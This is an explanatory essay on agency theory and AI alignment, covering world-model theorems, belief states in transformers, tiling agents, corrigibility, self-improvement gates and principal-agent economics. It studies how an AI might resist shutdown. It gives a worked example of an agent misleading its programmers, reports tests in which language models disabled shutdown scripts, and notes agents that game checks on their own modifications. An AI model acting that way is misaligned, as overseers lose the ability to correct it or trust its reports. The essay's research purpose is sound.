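*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions change the world. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. The probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state stays the same over time. A world model here means an approximation of these probabilities.

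The agent receives goals such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal of up to *n* steps, it succeeds with at least (1 − *δ*) times the highest achievable probability, where *δ* is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent works or how developers trained it.

The experimenter can recover the model by offering the agent either-or goals and watching its first move. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 30 per cent of the time. The experimenter asks it to push the door ten times, and to start by turning left if it is aiming for at most *r* openings or right if it is aiming for more. With *r* = 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38 per cent, so a perfect robot turns right. With *r* = 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65 per cent, so it turns left. From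 this switch, the experimenter can conclude that the door opens between about 26 and 35 per cent of the time. A hundred pushes would narrow this range to about one percentage point.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the theorem limits the resulting error in the estimate to at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent does at least half as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.1. The same bound holds for an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals of up to 501 steps. For rare events, the error can be larger relative to the probability. If *P* is 0.01, the first agent's error could be 0.02, twice the probability, so a capable agent may still be ignorant of unlikely disasters.

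Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. They need to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from their choices. The theorem also implies little about an organism with a single task. E. coli can't be given a different goal, so its simple record of recent concentrations is no evidence against the theorem.

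An experimenter can use this theorem to recover facts about the world and then check them, whereas the coherence theorems can assign beliefs to an agent that acts at random. Richens and colleagues ran this test in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents with different amounts of experience. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to 10 deep | Goals up to 50 deep | Goals up to 600 deep |
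|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still worked well on average.

The remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience. There were 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 steps gave an agent about 100 observations of each. By a rough calculation, an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the smallest error in the table. However, the researchers had built each agent to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, but not that an agent built without one will acquire one. A better test would use agents trained only by trial and error.

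*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may act partly at random, provided that *δ* is below one half. Without that limit, it could choose between the two options by coin toss every time and still do at least half as well as possible, so its choices would reveal nothing.

The agent also no longer needs to see which state it is in. Oddly, even an agent that can't tell any states apart still has to "know" how the world works, because the goals refer to the hidden states. The agent can do as well as possible by moving at random after its first move, so it only has to work out in advance which option is likelier to succeed. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and may fail if the agent has to hurry. The extension is mathematically valid,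 but it covers fewer realistic agents than its title suggests.

Neither version shows whether an agent uses its model to plan or where the model is. The information might exist only in the full set of the agent's answers to different goals. To find a world model inside a network, researchers need a theory that predicts how the network would represent it.

### What belief should look like inside a network

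Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, describes what an observer must keep track of to predict a process as well as possible. Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and keeps repeating this cycle. An observer who doesn't know where the machine is in the cycle starts by giving each of the three positions a probability of one third. After each digit, they multiply the probability of each position by the chance that it would produce that digit, shift each result to the next position, and rescale the results to add up to one. This list of probabilities is called a belief state.

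If the observer sees a 1 and then a 0, either the 1 was random and the cycle has just restarted, or the 0 was random. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it was before the observer saw anything. But the observer has now ruled out one of the three positions, which will help predict later digits. Someone who remembered only the odds for the next digit would lose this information.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, would keep track of belief states even though they are trained only to predict the next symbol. When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about which state the process is in. For a process called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal,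 a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues could calculate every point in this fractal from the process alone.

They then trained a small transformer on the output of Mess3. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. They used linear regression to look for a flat projection of the final layer's 64 numbers that matched the triangle, and the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the projection to a fifth of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the projected points collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

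The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks. In Mess3, the belief state and the probabilities for the next symbol can each be calculated from the other by a linear formula, so a network that represented only those probabilities would show the same fractal.

A second process distinguishes between these explanations. It generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same odds for the next bit. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between belief states with the distances between their counterparts in the network, and found an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. R² was only 0.31 when they used distances between the next-bit odds instead of between belief states.

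This result counts clearly against the simpler explanation. However, the geometry was missing from the final layer and appeared when the researchers combined all the layers. They explain that the network can discard distinctions before the final layer if they no longer affect its next prediction. This makes sense, but the theory had not specified which layers to examine, and using more layers gives the regression more inputs.

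### Belief states in larger models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested the prediction on six openly available language models from three developers, the largest with nine billion parameters. They gave each model a single prompt of 20,000 letters, such as F, Q and V, produced by one of 40 artificial processes, without first training it on those processes. They designed 30 of the processes themselves, so the models' training data is unlikely to have included them.

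The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear regression could recover the belief states from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For Mess3, theory implies that the activations should hold no more information about belief than about the next letter's odds, and the researchers found no more.

They also changed the activations directly. When they replaced the part that encoded the belief state with a suitable substitute, the model predicted about as well as before. When they substituted an unrelated belief state, its predictions became much worse. This is stronger evidence than the regression alone, which could pick up information the model never uses.

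Balcells and colleagues found that the models' activations often contained better predictions than the models gave as output. The model featured in the main results typically predicted about as well as a predictor that looks only at the last three to five letters, and the smallest model sometimes did no better than one that looks at a single letter. The researchers had chosen processes that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often language models form belief states in general.

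Models trained on ordinary text are harder to test because nobody knows the text's hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model on artificial text with a hidden variable that takes eight values. The belief state was readable from the model's activations, though it was noisier than an ideal observer's. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for similar shapes in large models trained on real text, but notes that researchers still cannot confirm that those shapes represent beliefs.

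### Good predictions without the expected model

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts well can use what it has learned in a new task. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would go from the shapes of their orbits. Newton explained the orbits by a force, which let him solve many other problems too.

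Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It accurately predicted orbits even in systems outside its training data. They then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force on a planet. Those examples should have been enough for a network that had learned Newton's mechanics, but the transformer predicted the forces poorly. A program that searched for the formula that best described its predictions found a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for different parts of the data.

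Researchers ran a similar test on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on a few labelled games, and looked at how it labelled others. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on board positions should give those sequences the same label. Instead, the network tended to give the same label to games with the same legal next moves.

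Earlier researchers read the board position from an Othello network's activations and changed the network's predictions by editing the position represented there. Vafa and colleagues reply that many different descriptions of a game may be readable from the same activations, so finding one doesn't show that the network relies on it in a new task.

### Does this contradict the theorems?

The orbit network takes no actions and pursues no goals, so it doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The two papers also use the term "world model" differently. For Richens and colleagues, it is an approximation of what happens next, and a network that accurately predicts a planet's next position already has something close to that. Vafa and colleagues require a compact structure that the network applies to new problems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes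 that the term remains ambiguous and also covers video generators and learned simulators.

The earlier theorem, by Richens and Everitt, is closer to what Vafa and colleagues tested because it concerns causes. It implies that an agent without a causal model must do badly after some change in the world. Vafa and colleagues changed the network's task instead, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, although the network's failure fits the general idea. Researchers could test the theorem more directly by changing the sun's mass halfway through an orbit, giving the network the new mass, and checking whether its predictions get worse.

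The Othello result comes closest to a conflict with computational mechanics. Two boards can allow the same next moves but lead to different games, so a very good predictor should distinguish them. The network may do so in its middle layers but drop the distinction before the output, as the small transformer did with its three-bit process. Further training that relied mainly on the final layer would then miss the distinction. Researchers could check this by training a new output on an earlier layer. If the resulting network grouped games by board, both results could be right. If it still grouped them by legal moves, the result would count against the idea that networks use belief states in new tasks.

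Experiments can't refute a proof, so tests of the theorems can only show how closely real agents meet the assumptions. An experiment could refute the belief-state theory, though, by finding a network that predicts well without the geometry the theory describes. The theory's success so far is therefore more informative than another confirmation that the theorems' method works.

### Will the results hold for later networks?

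The theorems concern what an agent can do, so they would apply equally to an AI with a completely new design. Their guarantees also get stronger as agents become more capable. But the theorems assume a world with a limited number of states and fixed probabilities, whereas an advanced AI would act among people who learn and adapt to it.

The belief-state measurements depend more on present designs. A later network might keep the same information in a form that linear regression can't recover, or spread it across several networks and a store of notes. In the theory's favour, Shai and colleagues tested it on a tiny network trained for the purpose, and Balcells and colleagues then confirmed it in much larger models trained on ordinary text. This is the kind of check that Evans and Thébault proposed for black-hole experiments. But both studies used transformers, so they are weaker evidence about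 other designs.

### Could a good theory speed up AI development?

A theory that explains neural networks may also help people build more powerful ones. Richens and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid the difficulty of learning a world model, so they have reason to build agents with explicit ones. They also suggest looking for small sets of training tasks that would force an agent to learn a world model. Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on their test also did better when trained further on related tasks, so a developer could use the test to choose between networks. The same results could also help with safety, because researchers who recovered an agent's world model could use it to predict what the agent's plans would do, even in a field that people don't understand well.

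When a reader asked Wentworth in 2021 whether his insights into abstraction might also help people build unaligned AI, he replied that he was worried enough to have considered keeping the work secret. He decided that publishing was strongly positive on balance because the alternative was to continue with networks that nobody could interpret. He added that he could easily imagine changing his mind if AI progress stalled. Presumably a new theory would then be more likely to restart progress, whereas it makes less difference when progress is already rapid.

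Researchers who share this worry face a trade-off, because the evidence that carries over best comes from the systems AI developers are already trying to improve. They could test a theory on bacteria or simulated physics first, and on neural networks only if it survives. This would avoid some unnecessary risk, but developers could still learn of a successful theory from the published biology or physics results. How much harm publication does depends largely on what developers would have done anyway. They were already building successful agents with explicit world models before the 2025 theorem, so it probably did little to speed them up. It would be much harder to decide whether to publish a method for making any network learn a better world model.

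## Alignment problems that may have no counterpart outside AI

A theory of agency might correctly identify the goals and world models of bacteria, markets and neural networks, and then of an advanced AI, but still not show developers how to make the AI accept correction, because none of the systems in the test fields had to accept it. Similarly, a theory of how beams bear loads can be right about wooden beams and about the loads on a steel tower without covering rust, since wood doesn't rust.

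Even if AI shares a mechanism with the systems studied in other fields and every test result carries over, a theory of agency could be true of AI but leave out what alignment needs. More tests of the same kind would not supply what is missing. The theory may not cover four problems: how an AI can trust a rewritten version of itself, how to make an AI accept correction, how to check a system more capable than its checkers, and how to avoid failures that allow no second attempt.

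### Trusting a rewritten version of oneself

Suppose an AI acts only after proving that an action is safe, and is considering replacing itself with a more capable version. It can't check each of the new version's future actions, because if it could predict them all, the new version would hardly be more capable. It has to argue in general terms that the new version will also act only after proving an action safe, and that everything it does will therefore be safe. An agent that can approve successors like itself in this way is called a tiling agent, because the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

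Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that the last step of this argument fails if both versions use the same proof system. The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. A consistent system that includes arithmetic can't prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true" unless it can already prove the statement itself. To see why, suppose a system accepts this principle for the statement that the moon is cheese, and consider the sentence L:

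*If L is provable, then the moon is cheese.*

A system that assumes everything it proves is true can prove anything, even that the moon is cheese. The proof uses a sentence L, which says "If L is provable, then the moon is cheese." If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable. From L and the fact that L is provable, it can prove that the moon is cheese, so by its assumption the moon is cheese. The system has therefore proved that if L is provable, then the moon is cheese. This is L itself, so L is provable and the moon is cheese.

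The AI could instead build a successor with a weaker proof system, which it can trust. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, and the chain eventually ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round this, one of which adds an unknown number *k* to the proof system. An agent trusts its successor's proofs as long as *k* is above zero, and *k* falls by one at each step. The chain can be any length because *k* can start at any size, but it is unclear what *k* would mean to a real agent. The mathematician Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), suggested that the difficulty might mean limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

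Bacteria and markets provide no evidence about the problems an agent faces when it reasons about itself and rewrites itself. E. coli doesn't reason about its daughter cells before it divides. People do reason about their future selves, but they can't inspect and rewrite their own brains. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on logics that become inconsistent for an agent that can reason about its own reasoning. An economist could test such a model on traders for decades without finding the inconsistency, because it appears only when the agent applies the logic to certain sentences about itself.

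Computer science comes closest to offering a counterpart. In 2006 John Harrison used a proof-checking program, HOL Light, to verify a model of its own core. To do so, he had to either remove an axiom from the version he was checking or add one to the version that did the checking. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that programs that modify themselves should supply a proof with every modification. Researchers could test theories of tiling on such programs to learn whether the logic works for software with a precise specification, but nobody has precisely specified what it means for an AI to act safely among people.

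Löb's obstacle may also matter less than it first seemed, because it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation by Stuart Armstrong. The paper says a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. It describes an agent that twice chooses between a green and a red button, with its memory of the first choice erased. The agent gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it decides each time separately, and thinks its other self will choose green with probability *q*, green is worth 10*q* dollars and red is worth 5(1 − *q*). It therefore chooses red whenever *q* is below one third, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself.

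Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind has no reason to rewrite itself if two conditions hold. Its rewards must depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks, and any action that belongs to a better overall plan must also look better by itself. They find the result unsatisfying because they assume that the agent's decisions fit together without explaining how the agent could know this. They also try weaker assumptions, but say that such theorems are still far from giving much practical advice.

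### Accepting correction

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps people's attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Any new agents it builds must also be corrigible.

Soares and colleagues study the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility comes from its normal work. If somebody does, the agent gets a fixed utility *c* for shutting down and less for doing anything else. They prove that if *c* is too low, the agent will use resources to stop people from pressing the button, and if *c* is too high, it will use resources to get them to press it.

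To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10, and it expects the programmers to press the button with probability 0.5. By spending 1 unit of utility on misleading them, it can reduce the probability to 0.1. Its expected utility is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* if it is honest, and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* if it misleads them.

Misleading them benefits the AI if *c* is below 7.75. If it could instead give up 1 unit to alarm them, raising the probability to 0.9, it would benefit from doing so if *c* were above 10.25. The less it has to give up to manipulate them, the narrower the range of *c* that removes both motives. If it gives up nothing, only a *c* of exactly 10 removes both.

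Armstrong had proposed giving the agent this compensation, a method called utility indifference. An indifferent agent has no reason to interfere with the button or to maintain it, so it might let the button break. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore also requires that the AI want to preserve the button even if it can modify itself.

Soares and colleagues also consider simpler solutions. They argue that penalising deception gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Making the agent uncertain about its goal does not solve the problem either. Suppose its goal is to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, but it has to find out what produces this. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

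Later work has not removed the difficulty. Thornley proved that agents with fairly ordinary preferences will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something else they value, and that more patient agents will give up more to do so. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it worked out how to escape human control, it would turn itself off instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent that wanted people to press its button might deliberately do harm to make them press it. Goldstein thinks this problem is not so serious, and notes that an AI with access to its own off-button would press it.

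Other fields contain many examples of resistance to correction, but hardly any of a capable agent that welcomes it. Animals struggle when caught, and selection generally favours whatever keeps itself going. Biologists could test whether a selection theorem explains this resistance, but they could not test a method for preventing it in the same way. Contracts, firms and the body's defences against cancer all resemble corrigibility in some respects, but none involves a designer choosing the goals of an agent that understands its off-switch and can mislead the person who controls it.

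### Checking a more capable system

The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves. If they could have, they would have played as well as it did. But they understood how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses Deep Blue to introduce the problem of reasoning about a system whose exact choices one can't predict. The term comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write convincingly about characters far more intelligent than himself. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on a harder case, in which an AI must reason about future versions of itself that may far surpass human intelligence.

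Chess is an easy test because anyone can see who won, and Deep Blue had no model of the people judging it. A highly capable AI might produce results that people can't judge, and it might take their likely judgments into account when producing those results.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies an automated gate that decides whether to accept changes an AI proposes to itself. It proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept all improvements and nothing else. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. The same construction works against a gate that only has to find one improvement among many proposals, and letting the gate make random choices doesn't help.

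A gate can succeed at the more limited task of running a finite number of proposals for a fixed time each and picking one that does better than the current version on that test. But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. This could happen, for instance, if each new version did better during the test period and worse afterwards.

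The theorem does not rule out a safe gate, because developers can give up some improvements. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a harmful change, and a strict gate might accept enough good changes to be useful. The theorem also covers every possible program, including ones built to defeat the gate, and a real AI might rarely propose anything like them. How often it would do so is an empirical question, but tests on bacteria or gases cannot answer it, because neither bacteria nor gases take the experimenter's criteria into account.

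Human institutions have long struggled to check experts. In the comments on his 2021 plan, Wentworth argued that delegation cannot solve this problem. Someone who can't tell real experts in a field from prestigious fakes probably can't tell which advisers can, or who would be good at choosing those advisers.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

Soares and colleagues observe that as an AI's goals become more complex, programmers are less likely to specify them perfectly on the first try. With the systems of 2015, programmers could stop the program and fix it. A more capable AI might be able to prevent this, and it might behave as its programmers wanted until it was strong enough to do so. Its earlier good behaviour would then be poor evidence about what it would do next.

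In most test fields, researchers can try again as often as their budget allows. A theorist who revises a theory after each failed experiment on bacteria will eventually have one that fits. For alignment problems that allow only one attempt, it is more important to know how often a theory's first prediction about an unfamiliar system is correct. Researchers could measure this by leaving the theory unchanged, testing it on systems nobody has applied it to, and counting every first prediction, right or wrong.

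The first attempts to apply coherence theorems to markets, natural abstractions to the Game of Life and natural latents to image editing all failed. Even a perfect record would leave a lot of doubt, because a theory whose first predictions were wrong 14 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting twenty in a row right.

An AI that could tell a rehearsal from the real thing might behave differently in each. Engineers in other fields also sometimes have to succeed on the first attempt, but they may not face this problem. Before the first Moon landing in 1969, for example, another crew rehearsed the descent to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. The rehearsal was useful because the Moon's gravity would be the same on the next flight.

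### Does reflection separate people from bacteria?

In the discussion of Wentworth's plan, Garrabrant suggested that reflection, meaning an agent's reasoning about itself, might be an important difference between E. coli and a human. If so, Wentworth was perhaps studying agents in general, while MIRI studied the narrower class of reflective agents. Garrabrant also agreed with Wentworth that one can understand E. coli without understanding humans. This supports the objection, because a theory could then fully explain E. coli without helping with tiling.

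Garrabrant was less sure that the line between the two is sharp. E. coli behaves as if its actions came from a search for actions that would be good if the same search produced them. Such a search refers to itself, though nothing in the cell's machinery works this way. Wentworth replied that the fitness function, the standard by which evolution selects organisms, builds in some reflection for both bacteria and humans. Humans also have an explicit model of themselves inside their world model. If he is right, biologists could use bacteria to study the first kind of reflection but not the second, which an AI would need to reason about its successor.

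Wentworth expects reflection to be central to rapid self-improvement in AI, but much easier to analyse once researchers understand the rest of agency. He admits that the many impossibility results in logic and computing are a good reason to expect the opposite. He thinks reflection will make more sense once theorists know, for example, how abstraction gives an agent a map that is smaller than the territory but still reliable. This is plausible for self-models in particular, since an agent can't hold a complete copy of itself and must use a summary. He says that if he had expected reflection to be the bottleneck, his work would have looked much more like MIRI's.

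Someone asked Wentworth whether he would see progress if all of MIRI's problems were suddenly solved. He expected real solutions to bring a lot of general theory with them. If a solution to the tiling problem came without such theory, he would be suspicious and expect trouble when people applied the solution.

A remark in his AXRP interview is hard to reconcile with leaving reflection until later. He compared concepts such as intelligence, optimisation and world models to force, mass and acceleration, which Newton had to work out together because the relationship between them showed that they were the right concepts. If an agent's model of itself belongs to this group, theorists who postpone studying it may settle on the wrong versions of the other concepts. The logics that fail for reflective agents illustrate this risk, since they seem adequate until an agent applies them to itself.

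If tiling agents were treated as a baseline model of evolution, as Wentworth proposes, biology would provide a real test of a theory about which properties persist. However, evolution preserves a property largely by eliminating the copies that lose it. Suppose each copy has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a property. After 100 generations, a single line of descent has only a 37 per cent chance of still having it, although a population could keep it indefinitely if the copies without it died. An AI that rewrites itself may be a single line of descent, and developers can't rely on its faulty versions dying out.

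### Will a powerful AI be more like an ideal agent?

Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, asked Wentworth why he studied the agents around us rather than the best possible agent. Developers will try to build good agents, and those agents may try to improve themselves, so a very powerful AI might be more like an ideal agent than like E. coli.

Wentworth replied that the ideal agent is a limit that real agents approach. He expects humans to be closer to it than E. coli, and both to be much closer than a rock. But theorists can't find the mathematics of the ideal by searching every possible theorem, so they need intuitions about how it should work, which they get from real agents. When a real agent doesn't match the mathematics, he takes this as a strong hint that the mathematics is wrong. His example was the failure of the coherence theorems in financial markets.

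But a mismatch can also mean that the real agent falls short of the ideal, as Soares argued about Wentworth's traders. A theorist needs a separate way to tell whether a real agent could do better in order to learn about the ideal from it.

Agents also may not approach the limit smoothly. Someone who had studied water only between 10 and 90°C would have no reason to expect ice. Likewise, observing an agent that can't reason about its off-switch gives us little warning of what it will do once it can. Soares and colleagues similarly note that simple agents are easy to program to shut down, and that the problem appears only when an agent can consider ways to avoid shutdown.

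### Tests on present AI systems

In 2015, Soares and colleagues listed several ways a future AI system might avoid being shut down, including disabling the shutdown code, manipulating its programmers and building new agents without a shutdown button. This was speculation at the time, but ten years later researchers observed language models disabling shutdown code in tests.

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave language models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models received a message that the computer would shut down if they asked for another problem. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown program so that they could finish, in some cases even though they had been instructed to allow the shutdown. How often this happened depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.

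Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers clearly told the models they tested that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the models stopped interfering. In later tests, Palisade found that clearer instructions greatly reduced the interference but did not end it in every model.

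These experiments show that researchers no longer have to get all their evidence about corrigibility from other fields, but the experiments cover only a small part of the problem. The models faced a shutdown script in a contained test, and didn't have to mislead anyone or build a successor. People could read every command and see what had happened. The experiments also don't establish whether a model had anything like a lasting goal or was just trying to finish its current task.

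Current AI systems also modify themselves to some extent. Moser and colleagues describe agents that revise their own prompts and propose changes to their own components, and report that such agents now routinely learn to pass the checks on these changes without really improving. Researchers can study this self-modification directly. But an automated test suite usually determines whether a change is accepted, so the agent does not have to work out whether it can trust its modified successor.

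The shutdown theorems suggest a more informative experiment than counting how often models interfere with shutdown. Researchers could give a model a point for each problem it solves and a set number of points for shutting down, while keeping the instructions about priorities the same. A model that maximises points should interfere when shutting down earns less than solving the remaining problems, and bring about its own shutdown when shutting down earns more. If the model is only confused about its instructions, the number of points should make little difference. The researchers would first have to check that points influence the model's other choices, since a model unaffected by points would give the same result as a confused one.

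If the model behaved as the theorem predicts, this would be better evidence about advanced AI than the same result in an animal, and the theorem would not depend on how developers build later systems. But any such test can detect resistance only if the model resists while people can still stop it, so an AI that waited until it could succeed would pass.

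## How far partial counterparts can be used

Contracts and the body's defences against cancer each share only part of an alignment problem, so they are partial counterparts of it, as a crash-test dummy is of a driver. The dummy has a person's weight and joints but no reflexes, so engineers can use it to test whether a seat belt will hold, but not whether a driver will brake in time.

To judge a partial counterpart, a researcher can list what the two situations have in common and how they differ, then check whether any step in the argument for a particular conclusion depends on something they don't share. A counterpart may therefore support one conclusion about AI but not another.

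### Contracts that leave things out

Ideally, an employment contract would fix the worker's pay for every action in every possible situation. Economists call this a complete contingent contract and have long recognised that hardly anyone can write one. People can't foresee every situation, drafting costs money, and a court can't enforce a term if nobody can verify whether the worker kept it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that AI developers face much the same obstacles when they write a reward function, the rule that scores an AI's behaviour during training. For example, OpenAI once rewarded an AI for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

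They conclude that developers should routinely expect misspecified rewards. This conclusion carries over well because it depends only on the limits of the people who write the rules.

Economists have also studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that it can be better not to reward the measurable part at all. To illustrate with a simplified version, suppose a bonus for test scores leads a teacher to spend *h* more hours on test practice, and each of those hours takes *k* hours from other teaching. If an hour of practice is worth *a* to the pupils and an hour of other teaching is worth *v*, the bonus changes what they gain by

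*h*(*a* − *kv*).

If *a* is 1, *v* is 3 and *k* is 0.5, the pupils lose half a unit for every extra hour of practice.

The result requires only that doing more measured work means doing less unmeasured work, so it can apply to an AI even though an AI, unlike a teacher, doesn't get tired. For example, a self-driving car rewarded for speed may stop letting other drivers merge. Developers could test this by raising the reward for speed in steps and asking people to rate a sample of journeys for courtesy.

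Other remedies from economics carry over less well. An owner who can't tell how hard a manager works can sell the manager the firm. The manager then keeps all the profit and so has a strong reason to work hard. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that developers could similarly reward an AI for the results of the whole enterprise. For example, the reward for a program that labels photographs for a social network might also depend on the network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage. This might help, but the sale works for the owner because she has been paid and no longer needs to care what happens to the firm, whereas nobody can pay humanity in advance for its future. Advertising revenue is also only a rough measure of what people value.

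One economic result could even be dangerous if applied to AI. In a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, employees put less effort into finding good projects if they expect the boss to overrule them, so a boss can gain by staying uninformed. Staying uninformed makes sense when the worst outcome is a project the boss likes less. But if the agent might do serious harm, an uninformed supervisor loses the chance to prevent it.

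### What courts and customs supply

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that learned to carry boxes across an empty room and now has a vase in its path. The robot gets a reward only for moving boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes would walk round the vase. She would expect to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed if she broke it, and a court could settle a disagreement with her employer about what the contract implied.

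A rule against disturbing anything wouldn't solve the problem. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need to treat injured patients, the mover should perhaps let the vase break, unless the patients believe the vase is sacred and that breaking it would make them less likely to recover. People settle such cases by working out what their community would condemn. The conclusion that a short contract is good enough therefore depends on institutions and habits that the robot lacks.

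Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that predicts which actions a community would judge wrongful and treats them as penalties, a little like guilt in people. Fines and dismissal seem harder to transfer to a machine. Language models have since learned a great deal of common sense from text, and many could say that a mover should avoid knocking over a vase, but an AI that can predict disapproval won't necessarily avoid causing it. Developers can also misspecify the penalty, like any other term in the reward function. If the AI learns to predict how people react to what they see, it could reduce the penalty for breaking the vase by hiding the pieces. A human mover might do the same, but she would be hiding them from people about as clever as she is, which may not be true of an AI.

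### Do smarter agents cause more trouble?

The economist Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* draws on economic research about delegation, in which a principal gives a task to an agent, to answer the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano feared that AI systems would pursue easily measured substitutes for what people want, and that people would gradually lose control. Hanson replied that economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions and noisy results, but have not found that smarter agents make it harder. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable ones.

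A small example shows how such models work. A project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the manager works and 0.4 if the manager doesn't. Working costs the manager 10. The owner sees only the result, can't fine the manager, and pays a bonus *b* for success. The manager works if

0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*,

so the bonus has to be at least 25. The manager's expected pay is then 20 for work that costs 10. Economists call the surplus of 10 an agency rent. A genius would earn the same rent as anyone else who can compare two numbers, because the model contains only two actions.

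Suppose a cleverer manager discovers how to fake success, which costs 1 and always earns the bonus. Faking is worth 24 to the manager, while working is worth only 10. If a faked success costs the owner 1,000, delegating is disastrous for the owner. But neither the option of faking nor the figure of 1,000 came from economic theory.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a reply to Hanson, Carlier and Davidson (2020) point out that nearly all principal-agent models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent, whereas many accounts of AI catastrophe involve an action that nobody foresaw. After searching extensively and consulting economists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also warn that small changes in the assumptions greatly change the models' results.

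Most of the models also assume that someone enforces the contract. Stuart Armstrong objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that human agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument depends on institutions that could still punish a powerful AI. Carlier and Davidson think people would soon stop using AIs if they couldn't enforce contracts with them, but a commenter doubted that people would notice and react so quickly.

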